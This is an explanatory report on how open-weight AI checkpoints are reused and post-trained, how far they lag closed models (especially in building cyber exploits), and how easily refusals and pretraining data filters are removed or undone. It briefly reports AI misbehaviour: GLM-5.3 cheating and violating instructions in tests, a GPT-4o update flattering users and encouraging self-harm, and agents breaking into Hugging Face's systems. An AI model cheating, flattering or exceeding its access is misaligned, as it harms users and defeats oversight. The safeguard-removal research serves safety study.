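Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Another summarises about 250,000 customer support cases and calls a day.

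DoorDash's engineers had downloaded or tested models from at least six Chinese developers. The company had put 25 Chinese model families to uses that each cost at least $5,000 in computing and operation. That implies a minimum total of only $125,000, so the count is a better indication of how many models DoorDash seriously tried than of how heavily it relies on them. DoorDash told the committees it could replace most of them almost immediately, though one model inside a larger system might take up to six months to replace.

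Of the three, Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, built most extensively on the Chinese model it started with. To produce Composer 2, it added several times the compute used to train the original model. It was also the only one to sell the result as its own model.

The committees concluded that companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best closed ones. Bot Mutiny reports that the best American open-weight model came tenth in the ranking the committees consulted, behind six Chinese models. A letter to DoorDash, published in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026), adds that companies also want to avoid depending on the few firms that sell access to closed models.

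Airbnb and DoorDash paid nothing to any Chinese developer and had no contract with one. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) notes that spending figures can therefore be a poor measure of how widely companies use Chinese models. Customers can't tell which products use them either, as the launch of Composer 2 showed. The committees chose the three companies as illustrations, so the cases show what companies do with released weights but not how many do it.

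### What the download leaves out

Few people can run a very large model, even though anyone can download one. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, an open-weight model from June 2026, has 550 billion parameters, about half as many as Kimi K2. At two bytes each, they fill 1.1 terabytes of memory. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) lists 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips for the two-byte version, or two of the newer B200s for a version with weights rounded to four bits. At the rents that Denain and Wu assume for the similar H800, 16 chips cost about $17,500 to $35,000 a month, whether or not anyone uses the model. A service with many users needs several copies running at once. Training takes even more hardware. The post-training guide in NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* is written for a system that links 72 chips in one rack.

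A developer who wants to use RL also needs tasks to practise on and a way to grade them. For programming, existing software and its tests supply both. Legal work has no equivalent, so Harvey had to create all of Tenet's practice matters, with about 87,500 grading criteria. Harvey generated some of this material with AI and hired experts, through Mercor and other companies, to correct it and write more. It hasn't published the cost. As an illustration, if an expert paid $200 an hour spent three minutes on each criterion, the total would be about $875,000, close to the roughly $1 million that the chips probably cost.

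Developers also need to set up the grader carefully. Harvey chose Kimi K2.6 after comparing several models as graders, including larger and more expensive ones. When a group of attempts received nearly equal scores, Harvey had them graded again, because small grading errors could otherwise determine which attempts the model learns to imitate.

Some releases include training material as well as weights. NVIDIA reports releasing 50 million fine-tuning examples, 2 million RL tasks and 55 environments to run them in for its Nemotron models. This helps a developer who wants a generally capable agent, but a law firm or a delivery company would still have to turn its own work into training tasks. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra Training Recipe* also says that the published recipe does not fully reproduce the RL stage.

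RL on a model this large also takes rare engineering skill. The software that generates attempts and the software that trains the model on them round numbers slightly differently, so they can assign different probabilities to the same token. In a mixture-of-experts model, a tiny difference can also send a token to different experts. Training then updates the model using probabilities or experts that differ from those that produced the attempt, and the run can collapse. Fireworks AI, Harvey's partner for Tenet, built the two systems together to keep their arithmetic close. It also recorded which experts processed each token and used the same ones during training.

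Finally, the developer has to test whether the new model is better. Harvey tested Tenet on nine benchmarks. It had to build the most important one itself, the Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB), which has more than 1,200 tasks in 24 areas of law.

### Renting the training

Several companies now rent out the hardware, software and expertise for post-training. Harvey trained Tenet through a Fireworks AI service that customers control from their own programs, so it did not have to build a training cluster. Prime Intellect, which offers a similar service for Nemotron 3 Ultra, describes the work as a loop in which the customer defines a task, builds an environment, runs RL, tests the result and deploys it, then improves the next round with records from real use. These services can supply the tools for every step, but the customer still has to decide what counts as good work and provide the training material.

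These companies also supply researchers, who are scarce. In Sequoia Capital's *Building Frontier AI at the Application Layer*, Harvey explains that it works with several small AI laboratories at once because it has more research projects than its own staff or any single laboratory could handle. Renting replaces a large fixed cost with a smaller one for each project, but it does not make the chips cheaper to run, and the customer comes to depend on another supplier.

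### One set of tasks, several donors

Trajectory, one of Harvey's partners, tested how easily it could reuse its training recipe on a new base model. It had already post-trained Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super on legal work. When Nvidia released the larger Nemotron 3 Ultra, Trajectory applied the same data and recipe to the new weights and finished in under 24 hours with no new engineering, according to ZenML's *Rapid Post-Training of Open-Weight Models for Legal AI Applications* (2026), which summarises Trajectory's own report.

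On held-out LAB tasks, the share of criteria the model met rose from 52 to 83 per cent. The share of tasks on which it met every criterion rose from zero to 5.8 per cent, compared with 4.2 per cent for Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and 6.6 per cent for its Opus 4.6. If Trajectory used LAB's standard set of 120 held-out tasks, the three models passed about seven, five and eight tasks respectively, and those counts are too close to rank them. Trajectory also says its models cost at least ten times less to run than the leading closed ones. But ZenML points out that the report omits the number of chips, the amount of training data and the total cost, so readers can't tell whether the 24 hours were cheap or very expensive.

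Moving between two Nemotron models is also an easy test because the same company designed both. Harvey's other projects show that legal tasks and graders can work with quite different starting models, although each partner used its own training method.

| Donor | Developer of donor | Training partner | Type of work | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Nvidia | Trajectory | LAB, criteria met | 52% | 83% |
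| GLM-5.1 | Z.ai | Applied Compute | LAB, criteria met | 85.3% | 91.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | Baseten | Merger due diligence, criteria met | 46.1% | 60.1% |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | Fireworks AI | LAB, whole tasks passed | 10.8% | 19.7% |

The GLM-5.1 result comes from Applied Compute's *Training a State-of-the-Art Legal Agent with Harvey* (2026). Harvey's *Training a Legal Agent With Applied Compute* reports that this model passed 12.6 per cent of whole tasks.

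Nemotron 3 Ultra, the weakest donor, gained the most from legal training but still scored lower than two donors that hadn't had it. GLM-5.1 met more criteria, and Kimi K3 passed nearly twice as many whole tasks. The comparison is rough because the scores come from different testers and possibly different harnesses, but it suggests that switching to a better donor can improve results more than a day of post-training. A company can take advantage of each new release if it keeps its tasks, graders and training software separate from any one model.

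Applying the same recipe to a different donor model means repeating the training. Harvey and its partners had to do this for each donor, paying for the compute each time. That is affordable when the added training is as small as Trajectory's may have been, but much less so when it is as large as Composer 2's.

### Who gains the most

Released checkpoints probably lower the barrier most for a start-up that has some money and knows a specialised field well. Harvey could not plausibly have pretrained an equivalent of Kimi K3 to sell to law firms, but it could afford about a million dollars of chip time and the experts to write its tasks. Rented training supplied most of what it still lacked. A start-up without special data or customers gains less, because its competitors can download the same weights.

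Students save the largest share of the cost, since they could pretrain almost nothing useful themselves. *CS224R Final Writeup*, a Stanford student project, used a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on LAB. The model's weights take up about 18 gigabytes and fit on a single good graphics card. The students could also use Harvey's public benchmark. But a student who wants to do RL on a trillion-parameter model faces nearly the same hardware bill as a company, which open release does little to reduce.

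Large companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash could have paid for a closed model, so open weights mainly give them lower costs and more control. Release matters more to a large company that wants to build its own specialised model, because it may already have the data, staff and computers. Thomson Reuters, which owns a large legal publishing business, argues that a wide range of institutions can reach frontier performance by training open-weight models further. The results on LAB support this for particular kinds of work, but they don't show that such a model would match the best closed models in general.

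A rich state could pay for pretraining, so it gains mostly time and independence from released weights. The House committees found a July 2026 tender for a Chinese military cyber training facility that required DeepSeek's model. They also found another military project that called for models from four Chinese developers on a network cut off from the internet. A military can't run a foreign company's closed service on such a network, and the company could withdraw the service in a crisis. Released weights remove both problems, even for a state with no AI developers of its own. The state would still need enough chips to run the model and engineers who could adapt it without outside help.

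## How soon do advanced capabilities reach others through released checkpoints?

Anyone with the right hardware can use a released model from the day its weights appear. How soon others get a capability therefore depends mainly on the lag between a closed developer first achieving it and someone releasing a model that can do the same. Recent estimates of this lag mostly fall between three and seven months.

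### Falling costs and sudden releases

Capabilities would spread even if nobody released weights, because training gets cheaper as chips and algorithms improve. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe two effects of these improvements. The access effect is that more organisations can afford to train a model to a given level of performance. The performance effect is that each organisation gets more performance from the same budget. The developers with the most money can therefore reach new capabilities first, and may stay ahead while older capabilities spread.

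As an invented example, suppose a capability costs $100 million in training today and the cost halves every year. A company with $5 million to spend can afford it after t years, where

100 × (1/2)^t = 5

This gives t ≈ 4.3 years. By then, a leader that still spends $100 million on a model can train one that would cost $2 billion today.

Now suppose someone releases a model with this capability after six months. Matching it from scratch at that point would cost about $71 million, but a downloader pays only for the hardware to run it. The release also makes it cheaper to build a better model. If a better version needs another $5 million of post-training at today's prices, the small company would have to wait 4.4 years to afford the whole $105 million project without the release. With the released weights, it can afford the post-training immediately. The release brings both capabilities forward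 by almost four years. Falling costs also let richer organisations afford a capability before poorer ones, whereas a release makes it available on the same day to everyone who can run the model.

Reaching a given level of capability now takes less training compute, according to estimates that Epoch AI publishes with its Capabilities Index, a combined score from many tests. OpenAI used an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, released in March 2023. Moonshot used about a quarter as much to train Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, which scores 22 points higher on the index. Distillation from stronger models may account for part of the reduction.

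Z.ai's GLM-5.3 shows how much a developer can improve an existing base model. Z.ai released its predecessor, GLM-5.2, on 16 June 2026 and announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. According to the announcement, quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), the two models share a base and "every gain comes from post-training". Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as GLM-5.2 at developing exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw), according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

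Anyone who downloaded GLM-5.2 in June could in principle have tried to make the same improvement without paying for pretraining. They would still have needed suitable tasks, skilled engineers and possibly a lot of compute, as Cursor did for Composer 2.

### Measuring the lag

The usual way to measure the lag is to take an open-weight model released on date D and find the date T when a closed model first scored at least as well on the same test. The lag is then

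D − T

yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, applies this formula to the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another combined score. GLM-5.2 scored 51 and matched GPT-5.4, which had come out 3.4 months earlier. But the best closed model in the same comparison, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. An open-weight model can match a fairly recent closed model and still be much weaker than the best one.

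Epoch AI's overall estimates are similar. In October 2025, it put the average lag at three months, or about 7 points on its index. In May 2026, it put the average since January at four months, or 8 points. The index changed in between, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that open-weight models fell further behind. In October, Epoch AI compared the 7-point gap to the difference between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, but in the May scores those two models differ by less than 3 points.

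The result also depends heavily on what counts as a match. The table applies the strict formula to Epoch's May scores for three leading open-weight models. The lags are minimums because an earlier closed model could have reached the same score.

| Open-weight model | Release date | Score | Earlier closed model with a higher score | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | 148.2 | GPT-5 (150.0), 7 August 2025 | 5.7 |
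| GLM-5.1 | 7 April 2026 | 149.9 | GPT-5 (150.0), 7 August 2025 | 8.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | 151.6 | Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), 18 November 2025 | 5.1 |

Each open-weight model was better than the one before, yet the lag rose to eight months and then fell to five within two weeks. The lag moves this way because closed models improve in jumps. GPT-5 beat GLM-5.1 by only 0.06 points. If GPT-5 had scored slightly lower, the first closed model to match GLM-5.1 would have been a later one, and the lag would have been shorter. The scores are far less precise than that. Epoch's range for Kimi K2.6, for example, runs from about 3 points below its score to almost 8 above.

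All three lags are longer than Epoch's four-month average, presumably because Epoch counts matches more leniently. Epoch's 8-point gap also suggests a longer lag, since Epoch compares it to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

An older estimate of a six-month to one-year lag is still cited. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, attributes it to Epoch AI and notes that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* repeats it. Zhang appears to be citing an August 2025 Epoch analysis, which found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year. Large open-weight models catch up sooner, but fewer people can run them.

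### Why the lag differs by task

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) have also tested GLM-5.2. The table combines the results in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and CAISI (2026) with yaroslavvb's calculation.

| Test | Closed model with similar results | Lag in months |
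|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 3.4 |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | 4 |
| CAISI, cyber tests | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 |
| CAISI, all tests | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 |
| AISI, long simulated attacks | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | just under 7 |

The same model is thus three to seven months behind, depending on the test. Each of AISI's 70 short tasks requires a particular skill, such as breaking a cipher or working out what a compiled program does. The tasks range from ones a data analyst could do to ones for specialists with ten years' experience, and each model had five attempts at each task.

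The long attacks take place in simulated computer networks. One attack, The Last Ones, has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11, then stalled. AISI can't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep following a long plan.

DeepSeek V4-Pro showed a larger difference between short and long tasks. It matched Opus 4.5, released five months earlier, on the short tasks. On The Last Ones, a long attack, it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier and was not the best closed model even then. Open-weight models may therefore be further behind on long tasks than on short ones. AISI considers the long attacks weaker evidence because it has only a few test networks for them, and those networks have no defenders.

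AISI concludes that the lag in cyber capability is now four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. Its tests may slightly overstate the current lag, because AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models.

Outside cybersecurity, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of understanding furniture assembly from photographs. Zhang reports that the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below a leading closed model on a test of practical biology knowledge, which OpenAI ran before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Several other open-weight models did about as well. But when all the leading models score nearly the same, the test may be unable to distinguish between them.

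### GLM-5.3 and Claude Mythos Preview

Cyber capability is a useful test case because a leading developer once held back a model because of it. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to selected defenders, through a programme called Project Glasswing. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic's main concern was the model's ability to turn security flaws into the components of an attack and combine them into a complete one, rather than its ability to find the flaws.

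The chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's China committee write in the foreword to their November report that an open-weight model has since caught up with Anthropic's Mythos Preview. They cite an American developer's finding that the newest model from Z.ai (known in China as Zhipu) could build complete exploits at a comparable level, five months after Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. They add that NIST called the Z.ai model the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far, and conclude that nobody can still assume Chinese models are "safely six months behind" in areas such as cybersecurity.

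In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, published on 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write that GLM-5.3, like Anthropic's Mythos Preview, is strong at building complete exploits without human help. They had expected models as capable as Mythos Preview to reach malicious users eventually, and they say such models have now arrived. Anthropic ran the tests and sells closed models that compete with Z.ai's, so it benefits if governments see open-weight models as dangerous. This makes results from other testers more important, though it doesn't make Anthropic's tests wrong.

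NIST's finding comes from an assessment that CAISI published on 17 September. The assessment ranks GLM-5.3 against other open-weight models, so it supports the claim that the model is unusually capable but doesn't show that GLM-5.3 equals Mythos Preview. CAISI had earlier found that Kimi K3 was better than GLM-5.2, with Kimi K3 scoring 32 per cent on ExploitBench, which measures how many of the steps towards a working exploit a model completes. The best open-weight model for cyberattacks therefore changed twice between June and September.

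The five months in the House report run from Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview to the company's September post about GLM-5.3, so they slightly overstate the delay. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safety controls. If the two models are equally capable, the lag was between four and five months.

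Epoch AI's measurements suggest that they are not quite equal. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds that GLM-5.3 scored about the same as the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Six to seven months before August is January or February, before Mythos Preview. AISI had observed that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April, made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability since its testing began, so a model at the level reached just before them could be much weaker.

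The security company Irregular also found GLM-5.3 impressive but behind the leading models. The model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an open-weight model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Completing a scenario once doesn't show that the model can do it reliably, but an attacker who can keep trying may need only one success.

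Epoch AI also tested GLM-5.3 on real software. Developers of the Firefox browser publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update. GLM-5.3 used such fixes to build working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Building an exploit from a fix is easier than finding an unknown flaw, because the fix shows where the flaw is, but it is still a practical danger to anyone who hasn't yet received the update.

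The results support a narrower claim than the House report makes. Within five months of Mythos Preview's announcement, anyone could download GLM-5.3, a model that builds complete exploits. Anthropic describes Mythos Preview as the first model to do this without human help. It is less certain whether GLM-5.3 does it as well or as often.

### Does it matter if the leaders stay ahead?

Reuse may matter less than it seems because the leading developers keep improving their models. By the time GLM-5.2 matched the cyber capability of February's best closed models, Anthropic and OpenAI had better ones. For a business competing with the leaders, a capability that everyone else can download is no longer an advantage.

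The leaders also reuse their own checkpoints, including ones they never release. Suppose a leader has a checkpoint in April, a follower can download an equivalent in August, and each needs two months to improve it. The leader finishes in June and the follower in October. The release spared the follower a long and expensive training run, but the follower is still four months behind. To catch up, it would have to improve the model faster than the leader does. The measured lag may understate the real lag, because it compares open-weight models only with closed models that outsiders have been able to test.

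This objection is strong for commercial and military competition, where the aim is to have a better model than a rival, but much weaker when the concern is harm. If a model can break into a hospital's computers, a better model elsewhere doesn't make the hospital safer. The hospital remains in danger until someone improves its defences.

Attackers don't necessarily need the newest model either. The House committees report that in late September and early October 2026 someone breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports the committees cite, the attacker used an openly available Chinese tool for testing network security, which ran on a DeepSeek model. It is unclear from this case how much the model contributed, or whether the attacker could have succeeded without it.

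The lag between closed and open models helps defenders if they use it to prepare. AISI says people with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before similar capabilities become widely available. The partners in Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. But users remain exposed until they install the fixes, and Epoch's Firefox experiment shows that publishing a fix can help attackers.

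Defenders can use open-weight models too. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more, as reported in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Papadatos, a critic quoted there, calls this overstated because a hospital can't change its methods in a week, as a ransomware gang can. Both can be right, since a company with its own security engineers may gain more from a released model than it loses, while an organisation that updates its software twice a year probably doesn't.

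Benchmark scores may also overstate what open-weight models can do. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that closed models tend to be more robust and useful than open ones with similar scores, especially for people who constantly bring them new problems. In tests separate from its attack scenarios, Irregular found that GLM-5.3 violated instructions and cheated to reach some correct answers (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*).

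If this is right, the lag in general usefulness is longer than the measured lag, though probably not much longer for programming. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work in early 2025, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that lifted Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion. Poor robustness also protects less against attacks than it might seem to, because an attacker can discard the failures and keep the exploit that works, whereas an office worker needs an assistant that is right nearly every time. The Firefox exploits are therefore strong evidence, since they are working attacks on a real browser rather than test scores.

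Running a model costs more than downloading it, which limits anyone who wants to serve millions of users or run thousands of agents at once. The leaders have far more chips for both, but a single attack needs much less computing power. AISI calculates that, at the developers' advertised prices, an attempt at a simulated network attack using 100 million tokens costs about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A thousand attempts with GLM-5.2 would cost a criminal group about $46,000.

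A user who rents access at those prices depends on a hosting company, which could notice the attacks and close the account. To avoid this, the user would have to run the model privately, which for the largest models requires a server costing thousands of dollars a month. But if Epoch's 2025 finding about consumer graphics cards still holds, a model that runs on a good home computer will match today's frontier models within about a year.

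## Do safeguards and flaws pass to the models built on a checkpoint?

A company that runs a model on its own computers can notice an attack and close the attacker's account. Most of the protection around a closed model depends on this control, which lets the company filter requests and answers, watch for patterns of misuse and ban some customers. The company can also withdraw a bad version. According to Casper and colleagues, OpenAI went back to an earlier GPT-4o in April 2025 after outsiders found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm.

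The safeguards that a hosted service adds around a model do not come with the downloaded weights. A developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, but anyone who runs the model can leave it out. They can also leave out the hidden marks that some services add to AI-generated text and images, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), from the safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.ai.

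A downloaded model has only the safeguards that training built into its weights. A developer can build these in by training the model to refuse dangerous requests, or by leaving dangerous material out of pretraining so that the model never learns it.

### Refusals are easy to lose

Refusals come from post-training, so a base model has hardly any. Post-training leaves the underlying knowledge in place, and a little more training can remove the refusals at a tiny fraction of the model's original training cost. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's researchers made a version of gpt-oss that refused almost nothing and was otherwise about as capable. Casper and colleagues write that thousands of public text models exist specifically to get around safeguards. Most users therefore don't need the skill to modify a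 model, because they can use one that somebody else has already modified and published.

Downstream developers can also remove refusals by accident. According to Tse and colleagues, fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets can weaken them. A law firm that fine-tunes a model on contracts could make it less cautious without knowing it, unless the firm tests for this.

The other kinds of reuse probably vary in whether they pass on refusals. Adding all of Meta's post-training to another Llama base model made that model follow instructions and presumably carried over some of Meta's refusals. A distilled student model learns to refuse only if its training examples include refusals, and a developer who wants a good mathematics model has no reason to include any.

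### Leaving knowledge out of pretraining

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model lasts longer than training the model to refuse. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. One model was trained on all the data. For another, they removed every document that contained two or more terms from a list related to biological threats, about 8 per cent of the pretraining documents. A less strict version of the filter used a small classifier, late in training, to put back harmless documents that the list had caught. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the training compute.

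The researchers then tested the models on biology that is related to weapons but not dangerous in itself. Always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46 per cent on the public version of this test, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could guess from the options alone. When the filtered models had to judge each answer separately, they did no better than chance. On general tests, they did as well as the unfiltered model.

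The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on text about the missing subjects. Earlier safeguards, added after pretraining, usually failed within a few hundred steps, but the filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid the post-training safeguard used for comparison. That resistance to ordinary training is useful for reuse because most downstream developers aren't trying to remove safeguards.

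The ten thousand steps used 305 million tokens, still only about 0.06 per cent of the model's pretraining. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of reversing the filter at under $100 of chip time, provided the attacker already has suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues expect the text to be harder to obtain than the computing power. The public test and its accompanying documents cost over $200,000 to create, and they are a fairly harmless substitute for dangerous material.

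Newer studies have tried to keep models more thoroughly ignorant of dangerous subjects. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. With whole documents removed, the equivalent was about 1/30 of the compute. The token-filtered model also needed about 13 times as much retraining to gain medical knowledge as a model whose medical knowledge the researchers had suppressed after pretraining.

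Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further and trained against the unwanted subject. They filtered out medical documents, then used some of them for one training step in the opposite direction after every 50 ordinary steps, which made the model worse at predicting them. At 1 billion parameters, this model needed 20 times as much retraining on medical papers as one trained only on filtered data. Its general ability hardly declined, though it also lost some knowledge of biology.

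Developers usually release models that predict protein sequences openly. Maiwald and colleagues trained such models, with up to 3 billion parameters, on data that left out all viral proteins. The largest became clearly worse at viral proteins and stayed as good at most others, but $47 to $79 of chip time was enough to restore the lost ability.

| Model | Subject removed | Retraining needed to recover it | Share of pretraining |
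|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Ignorance, 6.9B | Biology related to weapons | up to 305 million tokens | 0.06% |
| DETER, 1B, filter only | Medicine | 0.1 million tokens | 0.0005% |
| DETER, 1B, filter and suppression | Medicine | 2.1 million tokens | 0.01% |
| Protein model, 3B | Viral proteins | 0.8 to 1.3 billion tokens | 0.25 to 0.4% |

The rows use different definitions of recovery, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Glarou and Jaggi count recovery as complete when the model predicts medical papers as well as an unfiltered model does, and a model can probably reach that point partly by learning the papers' style. But every share is well under 1 per cent. Even with the twentyfold improvement in DETER, an attacker needs only about a minute on one modern chip.

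It is unclear how the share of pretraining compute needed to undo a filter changes with model size. Larger protein models needed a larger share, but Rathi and Radford found the opposite for language models. Kimi K2 is about 150 times the size of the largest model in the table. If the shares for Deep Ignorance and the protein model applied to it, undoing a filter would cost about $2,000 to $70,000 at the rental prices used earlier, which would stop a casual user but not a funded group.

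Filtering training data also doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information that someone supplies later, for example through a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues found that a post-training safeguard helped with this, but none of their defences held when someone both retrained the model and supplied it with documents. Filtering seems to work better for removing knowledge than for preventing harmful behaviour. A model doesn't need rare facts to be abusive or to comply with a harmful request, and studies that filtered out toxic text had mixed results.

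The ability to carry out cyberattacks may be the hardest capability to limit by filtering training data, and it is also the one that has spread most visibly through open weights. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit abilities that are closely tied to useful ones, and they give hacking and defence as the example. A developer can leave out most virology and still have a good programming assistant, but the assistant needs to know how software fails.

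How thoroughly a developer filters also matters. OpenAI removed some hazardous material from gpt-oss's pretraining data and roughly halved several biology datasets. It compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained on the full amount of biology data, and found no clear difference on biology tests. Halving these datasets still leaves a model plenty to learn from, so this result doesn't contradict the others.

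### Testing what a modifier could reach

Safeguards in the weights can fail, so developers learn little about what others could turn a model into by testing it as released. Before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI therefore tried to make a dangerous version itself. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI wanted to know whether an attacker could raise the larger model to the level it calls "High" in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and whether the release would make open-weight models as a whole much more capable in biology. In biology, "High" means that a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat.

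Wallace and colleagues assumed a skilled attacker who had good RL software, specialist data and at most several million dollars for chips, but who could not train such a model from scratch. They removed the model's refusals and used more RL to train one version on biology with a web browser and another on hacking exercises. They compared the results with OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had rated below High, and with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

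In biology, the extra training helped considerably, partly because the model stopped refusing. The model still scored below o3 on three of OpenAI's four tests, and beat it by one point on the other. It was generally the best of the open-weight models, though often by a small margin. On outside tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1 with a browser.

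In cybersecurity the extra training made almost no difference. The original gpt-oss hadn't refused these tasks, and it mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up too soon. In the simulated networks, every model scored zero without hints. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either field, and the company released it.

The study is a better guide than a count of refusals, but it errs in both directions. Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival models the same extra training, which makes gpt-oss look like a bigger advance than it was. But their datasets were small, their tools were simple and they didn't try putting the filtered documents back, so a real attacker might get further.

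The result also becomes less reliable over time. Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for the SecureBio tests, so that comparison was already incomplete when OpenAI published it. Training methods have since improved, and better models have appeared that a downstream developer can use as teachers for an older one. Anyone running a worst-case test of GLM-5.2 in June would have had to anticipate the hacking ability that Z.ai added by August, through post-training alone, to make GLM-5.3.

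The budget assumed for an attacker can also turn out to be too low. Cursor probably spent several times as much on added training for Composer 2 as OpenAI's hypothetical attacker could spend. Cursor was trying to build a better coding model rather than cause harm, but its spending shows how much training a developer can add to an open-weight model.

Later releases affect OpenAI's two questions differently. They raise the level of capability someone could reach with gpt-oss, but they also make gpt-oss matter less, because an attacker would start from a better model. Wallace and colleagues warn that a developer can't rely on the second effect forever. If each release is only slightly more dangerous than the last, every release can pass the comparison while the total danger keeps growing.

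In the framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai, Tse and colleagues turn this approach into general advice. They recommend that developers test what others could get out of a model through fine-tuning, merging and distillation, and that they treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower measured capability than a closed one. Their example of caution is GLM-5.3, which vetted security partners evaluated before Z.ai offered wider access and finally published the weights. They also recommend new tests whenever the developer changes the training data, the post-training, the tools or the form of release. These triggers cover only the developer's own changes, so they don't call for a new test when someone else finds a better way to train an older model whose weights are already public.

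Researchers don't yet agree on how to do such tests well. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), it is still unclear how to estimate a model's worst behaviour under realistic tampering. Zhang argues that many developers' results are hard to compare because they never say which attacker they have in mind. Zhang proposes that they state the attacker's skills, knowledge, organisation, equipment, money and time in advance. OpenAI's study did much of this. Zhang also quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who warns that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

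### Flaws that come with the checkpoint

A downstream developer also inherits the donor's flaws, which can include political censorship. DeepSeek's R1 avoided subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests or gave the Chinese government's view of them. Much of this could be trained away, as safety refusals can, and in 2025 the search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version it had trained further to answer such questions. But a developer has to know which subjects to check. If a donor's pretraining data had left out a subject altogether, the gap would probably be harder to notice and fill, for the same reason that data filtering is harder to undo than refusals.

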